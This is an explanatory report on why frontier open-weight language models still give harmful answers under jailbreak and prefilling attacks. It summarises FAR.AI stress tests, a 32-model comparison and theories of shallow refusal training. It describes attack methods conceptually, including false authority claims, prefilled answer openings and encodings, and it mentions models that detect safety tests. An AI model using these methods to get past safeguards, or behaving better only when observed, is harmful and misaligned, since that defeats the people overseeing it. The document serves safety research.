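# Why frontier open-weight language models still produce harmful output under adversarial prompting, and how much room for improvement this shows

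## Open-weight models, refusal training and what counts as a failure

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a fragment of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that store what it has learned. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, keep the weights on their own machines and give users access through an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). Both kinds of developer train their models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, but users have found ways to get that help anyway, mostly by disguising the request or persisting with it. An input that does this is usually called an adversarial prompt or a jailbreak. These methods remain quick and inexpensive against open-weight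 models, even though the models themselves are now only months behind the best closed ones. Researchers disagree about whether this shows that developers have left safety work undone or that refusal training itself is limited.

"Open-weight" is a weaker label than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Outsiders can therefore test and modify the finished model, but they mostly cannot check its training data or how its developer trained it to refuse.

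The strongest open-weight model in late 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it at 337 points on an index of general capability on 3 December, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best publicly available closed model. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models and was 177 days behind. GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, DeepSeek's V4 series and Beam, Reflection's first open-weight model, are also among the leading open-weight models.

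Other measures give somewhat different lags. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag on its own capability index has averaged four months since January 2026. For offensive cyber skills, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. All of these estimates compare public releases, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Still, a lag of some months is short enough that the quality of an open-weight model's refusals matters in roughly the same way as a closed model's.

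### How a model comes to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens at this stage, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Text on that scale includes chemistry, microbiology and accounts of how people break into computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that developers have great difficulty removing it afterwards. A model that has only been pretrained has no particular tendency to refuse. It responds to a question by continuing the text in whatever way its training data makes likely.

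Developers can try to filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, with mixed results so far. Casper and colleagues describe filtering that sharply reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and another implementation that proved ineffective when its developers applied it to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Hacking is awkward to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before the open release. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cuts and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. The released model was still far better at exploitation than its predecessor,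 so developers also need refusal training to limit misuse of the knowledge that filtering leaves behind.

Developers train models to refuse during post-training, usually in several steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, for which the developer collects example requests paired with good answers. For harmful requests, the good answer is a refusal. The model learns to predict these answers by the same procedure used in pretraining, but on far less text.

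Developers then train the model on preferences or rewards. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), part of the International AI Safety Report, calls reinforcement learning from human feedback a common approach. In this method, people rate the model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings. Developers often train a second model to imitate the raters, then use its scores to train the first. A model rewarded only for refusing would learn to refuse everything, so developers also include harmless requests and reward helpful answers to them.

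*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a research-scale version of this step, using 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The harmless ones came from OR-Bench, a collection for studying over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. The researchers scored the two kinds with separate rewards, both scaled between 0 and 1 so that neither would dominate. They trained only a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the weights, and went through the data two or three times on eight processors. For every model in the experiment, the safety reward rose and then levelled off. Commercial developers use much more data, but the experiment suggests that a model can learn to refuse harmful prompts like those in its refusal training after very little training, compared with the trillions of tokens from which it got its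 knowledge.

Developers also use adversarial training, in which they invent attacks, find the ones that work and train the model to refuse those too. Bengio and colleagues credit it with real improvement in 2025 but add that attackers routinely find new attacks that succeed.

The most recent addition to refusal training is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. It suits reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The developer writes a policy stating which requests the model should decline, has a model produce reasoning that refers to the policy, and trains on the examples where the reasoning leads to the right decision. Afterwards the model can recall the relevant rule without being shown the policy. The idea is that a model that works out what a request is for should be harder to fool with unfamiliar wording than one that has learned what harmful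 requests look like.

What all these steps change is a set of probabilities. If x is the prompt and y1, y2, y3 and so on are the tokens of the answer, the model assigns the answer the probability

P(y | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × P(y3 | x, y1, y2) × …

Refusal training makes a model more likely to decline when a prompt looks harmful. It does not add a separate rule that inspects and blocks requests, and it leaves most of the model's underlying knowledge in place.

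### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Trained refusal is a model-level safeguard because it is encoded in the weights and distributed with them. System-level safeguards operate outside the model. They include filters on user inputs and model outputs, monitoring for suspicious accounts, and bans for people who misuse the service. Developers of closed models combine these safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.

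Running a downloaded model on one's own machine, or self-hosting, removes the outer layers of protection. AISI explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this worthwhile, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats such filters as trivial to disable. The downloaded model keeps its trained refusal and any gaps in knowledge left by data filtering.

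An open-weight model's safeguards are not permanent, because anyone with a copy can alter the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists further training for harmful uses and the undoing of earlier safety training as possible changes. Casper and colleagues count thousands of modified open-weight text models already in circulation with their safeguards disabled. Prompts still matter, because altering weights takes more skill than typing a prompt, and many people use open-weight models through someone else's service, where they can't reach the weights. Some researchers nevertheless conclude from the spread of modified models that prompts are the lesser problem.

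A developer also cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its closed model GPT-4o, learned that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the previous version. It could do nothing comparable with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A new release can fix a weakness for those who adopt it, but the old copies keep working.

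### Direct requests and attacks

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that failures should be identified by judging the response and ignoring the prompt, because a polite answer free of profanity can still contain detailed instructions for a crime. By the same reasoning, a harmless answer to a sinister-looking prompt is not a failure. The paper uses an automatic classifier that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm and keeps the highest score. Other evaluators use people, written rules or another language model, and the choice can change the results considerably.

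With a judge in place, the attack success rate (ASR) in its simplest form is a fraction:

ASR = harmful requests for which the attack obtained an answer judged harmful ÷ all harmful requests in the test

If an evaluator tries an attack on 200 harmful requests and the judge counts 150 harmful answers, the ASR is 75%. The baseline is the direct request, an undisguised harmful request that requires only the ability to type a message.

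A static attack uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts, the same for every model. The attacker needs to control only the user's message, and once the attack has been published, using it takes no skill. In an adaptive attack, the attacker or a program reads the refusals of a particular model or defence and revises the prompts in response. This requires sending many queries and seeing the replies, and it helps if no one is monitoring them. Attackers who host the model themselves can query it many times unmonitored, and the weights give them more information to use.

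A multi-turn attack spreads the request over several messages in one conversation, so it requires a service or program that keeps the conversation's history, as almost all do. Prefilling requires a less common kind of access, because the attacker must be able to write the opening words of the model's answer. The model then generates the rest. In the formula above, the attacker chooses y1 up to some yk, and the model computes probabilities only for what follows. A refusal normally appears in the first few words, which the attacker has already chosen. Providers of closed models decide whether to allow prefilling. Open-weight models support it natively, as Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in the largest study of prefilling up to that time.

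These classes overlap because static and adaptive describe how the attacker chooses the text, while multi-turn and prefilling describe where the text goes. For example, an attacker who inserts the same opening into every answer is using a static prefilling attack.

### Two tests by FAR.AI

On 11 May 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). *Security Stress Test* examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then a candidate for the most capable open-weight model. The team sent it high-risk requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every request when asked directly. The team then tried three attacks that required no machine learning expertise, and success rates were between 98% and 100% in every domain.

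| Attack | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time | Success across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for an earlier model | User's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | User's message and system message | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilled answer | User's message, system message and start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

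The system message is a standing instruction that whoever deploys the model places ahead of the conversation. The attack that needed the least access and time was the most successful, by a small margin. Someone had written this jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2, the new model's predecessor, and shared it on social media. The team used it on the new model without changing anything. Either DeepSeek had not trained the new model against this jailbreak, or the training had not worked. The test does not show which.

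The team used only DeepSeek's official API, so self-hosting cannot explain the result, and any filtering that DeepSeek applied on its own service did not prevent it. The model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, so the harmful answers were competent. The post does not give the number of requests or explain how the answers were judged. With rates this close to 100%, a stricter judge would have to reject a great many answers to change the overall conclusion, but the difference between 99.6% and 100% should be ignored.

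AISI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused its cyber tasks only occasionally, and that a few repeat attempts, with no disguise, got past those refusals. This may not contradict the model's 100% block rate on FAR.AI's direct requests, because that figure covers only requests chosen to be harmful on their face. AISI's tasks tested skills such as reverse engineering, which have many legitimate uses. A model can refuse every overtly harmful request and still rarely refuse tasks like these.

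The second test came six months later. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and FAR.AI had results five days later. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, which again covered chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When the researchers wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, using the same short text every time, the model gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The method worked in every domain they tested. The 99.4% is the highest figure and the 0.3% is a general one, but the increase is still very large.

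Each pair of measurements used identical weights, which contained the same knowledge. The models can evidently recognize these requests as harmful, because they refuse practically all of them when they are worded plainly. This rules out the simplest explanation of the failures, that the models were never trained to refuse such requests. Their refusal training fails after a modest change to the prompt or to the first words of the reply, and explanations differ on why.

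FAR.AI was looking for attacks that work, and its figures describe the ones it found. An average jailbreak from the internet might succeed much less often. The average success rate matters a lot for comparing two models, but it hardly matters to someone who wants to misuse one, because one reliable static attack is enough and can be copied.

### Two senses of headroom

People often say that a failure rate of 99% shows a great deal of room for improvement, which can mean two things. It can mean that the test is far from solved. Headroom in this sense is the difference between the failure rate and zero, which can be calculated directly from the result. It can also mean that developers could do much better with methods they already have. This reachable headroom is the part of the difference that another model, tested in the same way, has already eliminated without refusing too many legitimate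 requests.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of requests against model A, while the same attack succeeds on 30% against model B, the best comparable model, which answers legitimate requests about as often. A has 90 points of headroom, and B's result shows that 60 of them are reachable. If the attack instead succeeds on 88% of requests against B, A still has 90 points of headroom, but the test shows only two of them to be reachable. That result wouldn't prove that the other 88 are out of reach, since nobody may have tried to reach them.

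The condition about legitimate requests is necessary because any developer could otherwise bring failures to zero by shipping a model that refuses everything. The *Beam Model Technical Report* finds that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over conversation turns and categories of harm. That leaves 11.1 points of headroom on harmful requests, and Beam also failed to comply with nearly one in five harmless ones. Reflection reports that no other open-weight model on the Pareto frontier (those that no rival beats on both measures) refused or redirected a larger share of harmful requests. If so, no open-weight model in this comparison provides evidence that the remaining 11 points are reachable at Beam's level of helpfulness.

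The best evidence so far that the achievable room for improvement can be large comes from closed models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and calculated what finding one would cost an attacker. An attack that worked in every domain cost $58 to find for Grok 4.5, and one for cyber alone cost $24. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The team found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with this kind of search would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI concludes that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology", and that every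 weakness it found has a defence already in use somewhere.

That seems about right for Grok and Gemini, though the announcement gives no figures for how often the two strong models refuse legitimate requests. The inference is shakier for open-weight models. The defences that FAR.AI counts include refusal training, filters on input and output, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. Of these, only the refusal training remains when someone runs the weights at home. The leaderboard was not built to separate how much of the $14,000 comes from the weights and how much from the system around them.

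Kimi K3.1 Pro's result therefore shows up to 99.4 points of room for improvement on FAR.AI's test, but it alone doesn't show how many of those points are achievable. Finding out would require writing the same kind of opening into other open-weight models' answers, seeing whether any of them recovers and refuses, and checking how those models respond to an ordinary chemistry question.

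## The view that the failures are unfinished safety work

Open-weight models vary widely in how often they produce harmful text under prefilling, where an attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models with the same attacks. Under the strongest prefilling attack on one dataset, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B produced harmful text for 43.8% of requests and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B for 10.5%. Both models date from 2025 and are no longer near the frontier, but gaps like this are the main evidence for the most optimistic view of the failures, that they mostly reflect safety work developers have yet to do.

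Proponents of this view argue that models of similar size and ability fail at very different rates under identical attacks, and that these rates vary with the developer and its training recipe much more than with size. A developer whose model fails often could therefore do what a more careful competitor did, so a large part of the failure rate is a choice. FAR.AI reasoned in much the same way about the four closed models on its leaderboard. DeepSeek also released a model that was vulnerable to a jailbreak already published for its predecessor, which looks a lot like unfinished safety work.

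### The Huawei study

Li and colleagues at Huawei published their comparison in January 2026. The 32 models belong to 13 families, each a series of related models from one developer. They have between 3 billion and 235 billion parameters and were released between September 2023 and December 2025.

The team took about 22,000 prompts from five public datasets. AdvBench, XSTest and HarmBench contain plain requests. SorryBench and StrongReject contain thousands of requests disguised with 56 known jailbreak techniques, including role-play, encoding and strings of characters found by automatic search. As a further attack, the researchers had another model write text imitating the start of a cooperative train of thought, in a mild and a strong version. They placed this text either at the end of the user's message or at the beginning of the answer (a form of prefilling). The whole study took 4.6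 million calls to the models.

Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, judged each response nine times, and the majority verdict counted. If a model wrote out reasoning before its answer, harmful content in either part made the whole response a failure. Each model's overall score is

score = average over the five datasets of (highest ASR on that dataset under any version of the added text, or none)

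This is a worst-case score only within a fixed set of attacks. The strong prefilled version generally produced the highest figure, so the ranking mostly reflects resistance to prefilling. The average also gives AdvBench's 520 requests the same weight as StrongReject's 11,573.

The safest families by this score were OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3. The most vulnerable were Seed-OSS, the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (described below) and the old Mistral v0.3. The safest single model was gpt-oss-20b, followed by the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next-80B and gpt-oss-120b. Even the most vulnerable models had learned to refuse in some sense. For example, Seed-OSS's failure rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5% when the researchers wrote the start of its answer. FAR.AI later saw a similar result with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

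Li and colleagues found no general correlation between parameter count and safety, and in most families the larger models were more vulnerable. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in July 2024, did better than Seed-OSS-36B, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air and openPangu-7B, all of which came out a year or more later. Huawei, the researchers' employer, makes openPangu-7B, so they are unlikely to have designed the test to favor their employer.

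Other tests mostly support the finding that model size does not predict robustness. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found the same in seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five developers. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compared models that all had about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Under the same jailbreaks, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave safe answers 86.5% of the time and DeepSeek-7B-Chat 21.7%. Tests of gpt-oss by Cisco, the networking company, are a partial exception, because size affected resilience more than the choice between the standard model and a safeguard version.

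Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps between model families reflect "varying institutional investments in safety research" and how mature each developer's training pipeline is. They also think Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral put more emphasis on safety during 2025. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure investment. Nobody outside the companies knows how many people or how much computing time each one devoted to refusals. A developer might also have invested heavily in methods that didn't work.

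### What a change of recipe does

Comparisons between models from the same developer are more informative because they hold more things constant. Li and colleagues found the newer Qwen3-Next and the July 2025 revision of Qwen3-30B much safer than the original Qwen3 and Qwen2.5. They also found that attack success fell by 40.2% between Mistral's 7-billion-parameter instruction model of 2023 and its 14-billion-parameter successor of December 2025.

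The figures below come from SorryBench with the strong prefilled text, for models that reason before answering.

| Model | Developer | Harmful reasoning or answer | Harmful final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | Alibaba | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, July 2025 | Alibaba | 15.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, April 2025 | Alibaba | 35.0% | 13.7% |
| openPangu-7B | Huawei | 36.2% | 22.9% |
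| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 36.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 37.3% | 22.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | 39.0% | 20.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | 43.8% | 20.1% |

The two versions of Qwen3-30B, released three months apart, have the same size and architecture. Alibaba changed the later training, and the failure rate fell from 35.0% to 15.2%. This is close to the best public evidence that a developer can remove a large part of the problem in one revision.

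However, the gaps look smaller in the last column. Seed-OSS trails Qwen3-Next by 33 points when harmful reasoning counts, but by 13 points when only the final answer does. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judge sometimes flags reasoning that merely discusses a harmful request before refusing it. Counting the reasoning still makes some sense for open-weight models, because people who run one themselves can read its reasoning.

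Progress between generations is also less steady than it appears in the study. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses*, the original Qwen-7B-Chat gave safe answers to 79.0% of jailbreak prompts, Qwen2.5-7B to 35.4% and Qwen3-8B to 75.6%. The safety of Alibaba's models seems to have fallen and then mostly recovered, at least at this size and on these attacks.

A training recipe can also weaken a model's existing refusals. In distillation, a developer has a strong model write out its reasoning on many problems and trains a smaller model to reproduce it. DeepSeek did this in 2025, using its R1 reasoning model as the teacher and several Qwen and Llama models as students. The students got better at reasoning, but Li and colleagues found them less safe overall than the original models. The clearest case is Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta had already trained to refuse. With the misleading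 text at the end of the user's message, distillation raised its failure rate on AdvBench from 7.9% to 58.6%.

Li and colleagues attribute this to competing objectives. Training on a stronger model's answers adjusts the same weights that produce refusals, and the outcome depends on how much of the data covers reasoning, instruction following and safety. With too little safety data, the model can become less likely to refuse, even if no one intended this. They conclude that developers should treat safety as an explicit goal at every stage of training.

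They describe the loss as systematic, but it varied widely between models. Distillation made Qwen3-8B more resistant to misleading text in the user's message, lowering its failure rate on SorryBench from 16.1% to 9.0%, and hardly changed its resistance to prefilling. Some of the other students, such as Qwen2.5-14B, started as base models without instruction training, so they had fewer refusals to lose. Still, the Llama result is strong evidence that the recipe causes failures, because the architecture, size and pretraining stayed the same. It is better evidence of how easily a developer can lose robustness than of how easily one can add it.

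The Korean model A.X K2 is an example in the other direction. Its developer tested it on 224 Korean adversarial prompts, most of them multi-turn, with GPT-5 as the judge. In *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), attacks succeed 12.1% of the time against the new model when it answers without reasoning first, compared with 59.4% for its predecessor, 21.9% for Qwen3.5 and 66.1% for GLM-5.1. With reasoning switched on, attacks succeed 33.9% of the time against A.X K2 and 21.0% against Qwen3.5. The developer's own annotators wrote many of the prompts, so the test may resemble the model's training data. The drop from 59.4% to 12.1% shows how much one generation of work can reduce the success of attacks that a developer anticipates, though stopping attacks it hasn't thought of may be harder.

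### What developers publish about their own tests

If the failures are largely a choice, developers' incentives matter. People who download models can compare them on coding and mathematics in minutes, while the victims of misuse are rarely the developer's customers. Published safeguard tests give developers a reason to fix poor refusals by making them visible. Safety practices vary widely among developers.

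*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b avoids unsafe output on 96.7% to 100% of ordinary disallowed requests, depending on the category, and on 97.9% to 99.3% of requests with a known jailbreak from StrongReject inserted. Scores are lower on a harder set built to resemble real conversations, where, for example, the model's output was safe in only 69.2% of conversations about non-violent crime. OpenAI also trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted 11 of their 22 recommendations.

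OpenAI also explained part of its method. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), it filtered the pretraining data with tools built for GPT-4o, cut several biology datasets roughly in half, and then applied deliberative alignment. A competitor could copy the general approach from this description, but not the data.

The jailbreak scores on the model card come from known jailbreaks in the user's message. They don't cover attacks that put misleading text at the start of the model's answer, which anyone who downloads the weights can do. When Li and colleagues moved the misleading text there from the user's message in tests with StrongReject, the failure rates of both gpt-oss models rose by about 20 points.

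NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes refusal training that assigns each sensitive request a type of response. The model may offer a helpline, refuse with a short explanation, or answer only the harmless part. A classifier then removes unsafe responses. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task.

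In an outside test, *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) ran Nemotron 3 Ultra as an agent on tasks in finance, telecoms and file management. With no added defence, hidden instructions succeeded 48.6% of the time and direct harmful requests 70.5%, about the same as for Kimi K2.5. The researchers then used an automated search to design protective software for each kind of task. This reduced the two rates to 8.6% and 2.9%, and the agent completed slightly more of its legitimate tasks. So most of these failures were avoidable, but only with a system-level safeguard.

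Some other open developers publish safeguard tests, as Reflection did for Beam. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes a fully open model unrelated to Kimi K2, reports results on 72 safety datasets and 14,700 test prompts, including jailbreaks.

DeepSeek has disclosed much less. The table of contents of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists evaluations of Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but no section on safety or refusals. This seems to be normal among Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 2026 by nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), 31 of these models had a published safety result for the specific model, nine of them by launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure.

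A count of every release since 2021 presumably includes many minor variants, so the figure for flagship models may be higher. The companies may also test more than they publish. CAICT, a Chinese institute, has run a safety benchmark since 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Disclosure is at best a rough guide to how well a model holds up. Alibaba is one of the nine companies in the count, yet its Qwen3-Next came near the top of Li and colleagues' ranking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. Published scores can also overstate how well a model holds up. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that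 Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro can tell when they are being evaluated. If so, a good result might partly reflect good behaviour under observation.

The incentives may be changing. Ma (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reported that DeepSeek had just published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, held back some capabilities from the public version of its M4 model. Restricting capabilities is different from making refusals robust, and it is too early to know whether either company's refusals will improve.

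### How much a gap between models proves

When one model fails much more often than a comparable one, its developer can very probably do better on that test, since another developer already has. How much of the gap the developer can close depends partly on whether the safer model still answers legitimate requests, because some of the safer models may simply refuse more of everything. Li and colleagues report only attack success rates, although one of their datasets, XSTest, includes 250 safe prompts written to detect over-refusal.

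The ranking also depends on the judge. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* found that the order of its seven models changed with the definition of success. Large gaps, such as the one between the two Qwen3-30B versions, probably depend less on the choice of judge than small ones do, but the difference between third and fifth place means little.

In the Huawei study, Li and colleagues also tested commercial services. Anthropic and DeepSeek both officially let users write the beginning of an answer, which is called prefilling. On AdvBench, prefilling raised DeepSeek V3.2's failure rate from 1.7% to 59.6%, but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, only from 1.9% to 3.5%. Claude mostly answered with plain refusals, whereas Grok's service returned error messages, which suggests that Claude's resistance came at least partly from the model itself.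 If so, developers can train a model to recover from this kind of prefilled text, which DeepSeek had not done.

The better models are still not safe. Under the strong prefilled text, gpt-oss-120b failed on 35.2% of AdvBench requests without reasoning and on none when it reasoned first. Gemma 3 belongs to one of the three safest families, but one well-known role-play jailbreak succeeded every time against its 27-billion-parameter version. An average over many techniques hides this kind of weakness.

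Gaps might also shrink if attackers concentrated on the stronger model. Li and colleagues used the same added text for every target and left out both multi-turn and model-specific attacks. That is sensible for comparing training recipes fairly, but real attackers can use whatever works best against each model. The study found signs that different models have different weak points. Encoding the request multiplied the success rate against the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next by 4.4, and combining encoding with other tricks multiplied it by 4.1 against gpt-oss-20b. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), an attack that adapted to each target eventually succeeded every time against all 40 models, though gpt-oss-20b took the most effort. This evidence suggests that a developer who caught up with OpenAI's recipe would make attacks take more time and effort but would not stop a persistent attacker.

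## The view that refusal training has a ceiling

Some researchers expect persistent attackers to keep succeeding however much safety work developers do. They argue that pretraining gives a model the knowledge to answer harmful requests, and that refusal training changes when the model uses this knowledge without removing it. Developers can train on only a tiny share of possible prompts, so, on this view, some prompt will always get the model to use that knowledge. More safety work of the same kind would make such prompts rarer or longer without eliminating them.

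Most of the evidence for this view concerns current training methods, and it is fairly strong. The further claim that no method of this kind could ever succeed rests on a theorem whose assumptions are easier to dispute.

### Why trained refusals miss some prompts

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations that still frame most of the discussion. The first is competing objectives. A chat model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. For example, the prompt might include a harmless-looking style instruction that rules out the usual way of refusing. If the model follows that instruction, it starts to cooperate, and a sudden refusal after a cooperative start would be unlikely in ordinary text.

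Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. The model complied with 22% of the requests when asked to begin with an enthusiastic opening, compared with 6% when asked to begin with a neutral greeting. It complied with 25% when instructed not to use typical refusal phrases, and with none when those instructions were reversed. The sample is small, and 22% is only seven requests, but both differences are in the direction the explanation predicts. The explanation also fits the success of FAR.AI's false claim of special authority against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, since models learn to defer to whoever deploys them.

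The second explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can understand requests in forms that its refusal training never included. Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in a standard computer encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read them, and 91% of its responses were neither a refusal nor a relevant answer. GPT-4 could read them and complied with 34%. The more capable model was more vulnerable because it had learned to read the encoding but not to refuse requests written in it. Two and a half years later, encoding still helped attacks succeed against one of the safest models in the Huawei study.

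Combining tricks worked much better than using them singly. The best combination against GPT-4 succeeded on 94% of the requests, and the best against Anthropic's Claude v1.3 succeeded on 84%. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and all the role-play attacks failed against it, but other attacks still worked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) later used compound attacks to test the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, and found support for it.

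Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve either problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer typically trains the model to maximize something like

average reward − λ × distance from the original model

where λ sets how much the distance matters. The second term keeps the model fluent and capable, but it also ties the model to an earlier version that would answer almost anything. A larger model trained on the same objective faces the same conflict. It also understands more languages, formats and encodings, so refusal training has more to cover. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call safety-capability parity.

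This evidence is indirect, as the researchers acknowledge, because they couldn't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models. It also doesn't show that refusal training has a ceiling. Mismatched generalization would matter less if refusals carried over to new formats as well as the model's other skills do, which is what deliberative alignment is meant to achieve. Competing objectives are harder to remove, because a model that ignored instructions whenever they made refusal awkward would be less useful.

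### Refusals that stop after a few words

A trained refusal can also be weak because of where in the answer it takes effect. The probability of an answer to a prompt x is a product of two parts:

P(answer | x) = P(opening | x) × P(rest | x, opening)

Suppose that a model without refusal training begins a harmful answer with probability 0.7 and finishes an answer it has begun with probability 0.9. It gives the harmful answer 63% of the time. A developer could cut this to about 0.1% by lowering the first probability to 0.001 without changing the second. The model would look safe in ordinary tests, but an attacker who could make it begin the harmful answer would still get the full answer 90% of the time.

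Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the training of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B had done something close to this. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and compared each chat model with the pretrained model it came from. At each position k in an answer, they measured how far apart the two models' predictions for the next token were:

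D(k) = Σ P_chat(v | x, y1 … yk−1) × ln [P_chat(v | x, y1 … yk−1) ÷ P_base(v | x, y1 … yk−1)]

The sum runs over every token v that could come next, and D(k) is zero if the two models make the same predictions. D(k) was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as a model with no refusal training would.

Another experiment shows that training may need to change very little in a model to make it look safe. When Qi and colleagues started the pretrained models' answers with a short apology and refusal, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. People who write that they cannot help with something rarely go on to help with it, so a model that has only learned to continue text will usually continue a refusal as a refusal. Training can therefore reduce harmful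 answers by making a stock refusal a very likely opening. The trained Llama model began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with one of two such openings.

Qi and colleagues also explain why training tends to stop there. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, and people don't naturally write examples that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own answers. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, there is almost nothing to correct later in the answer.

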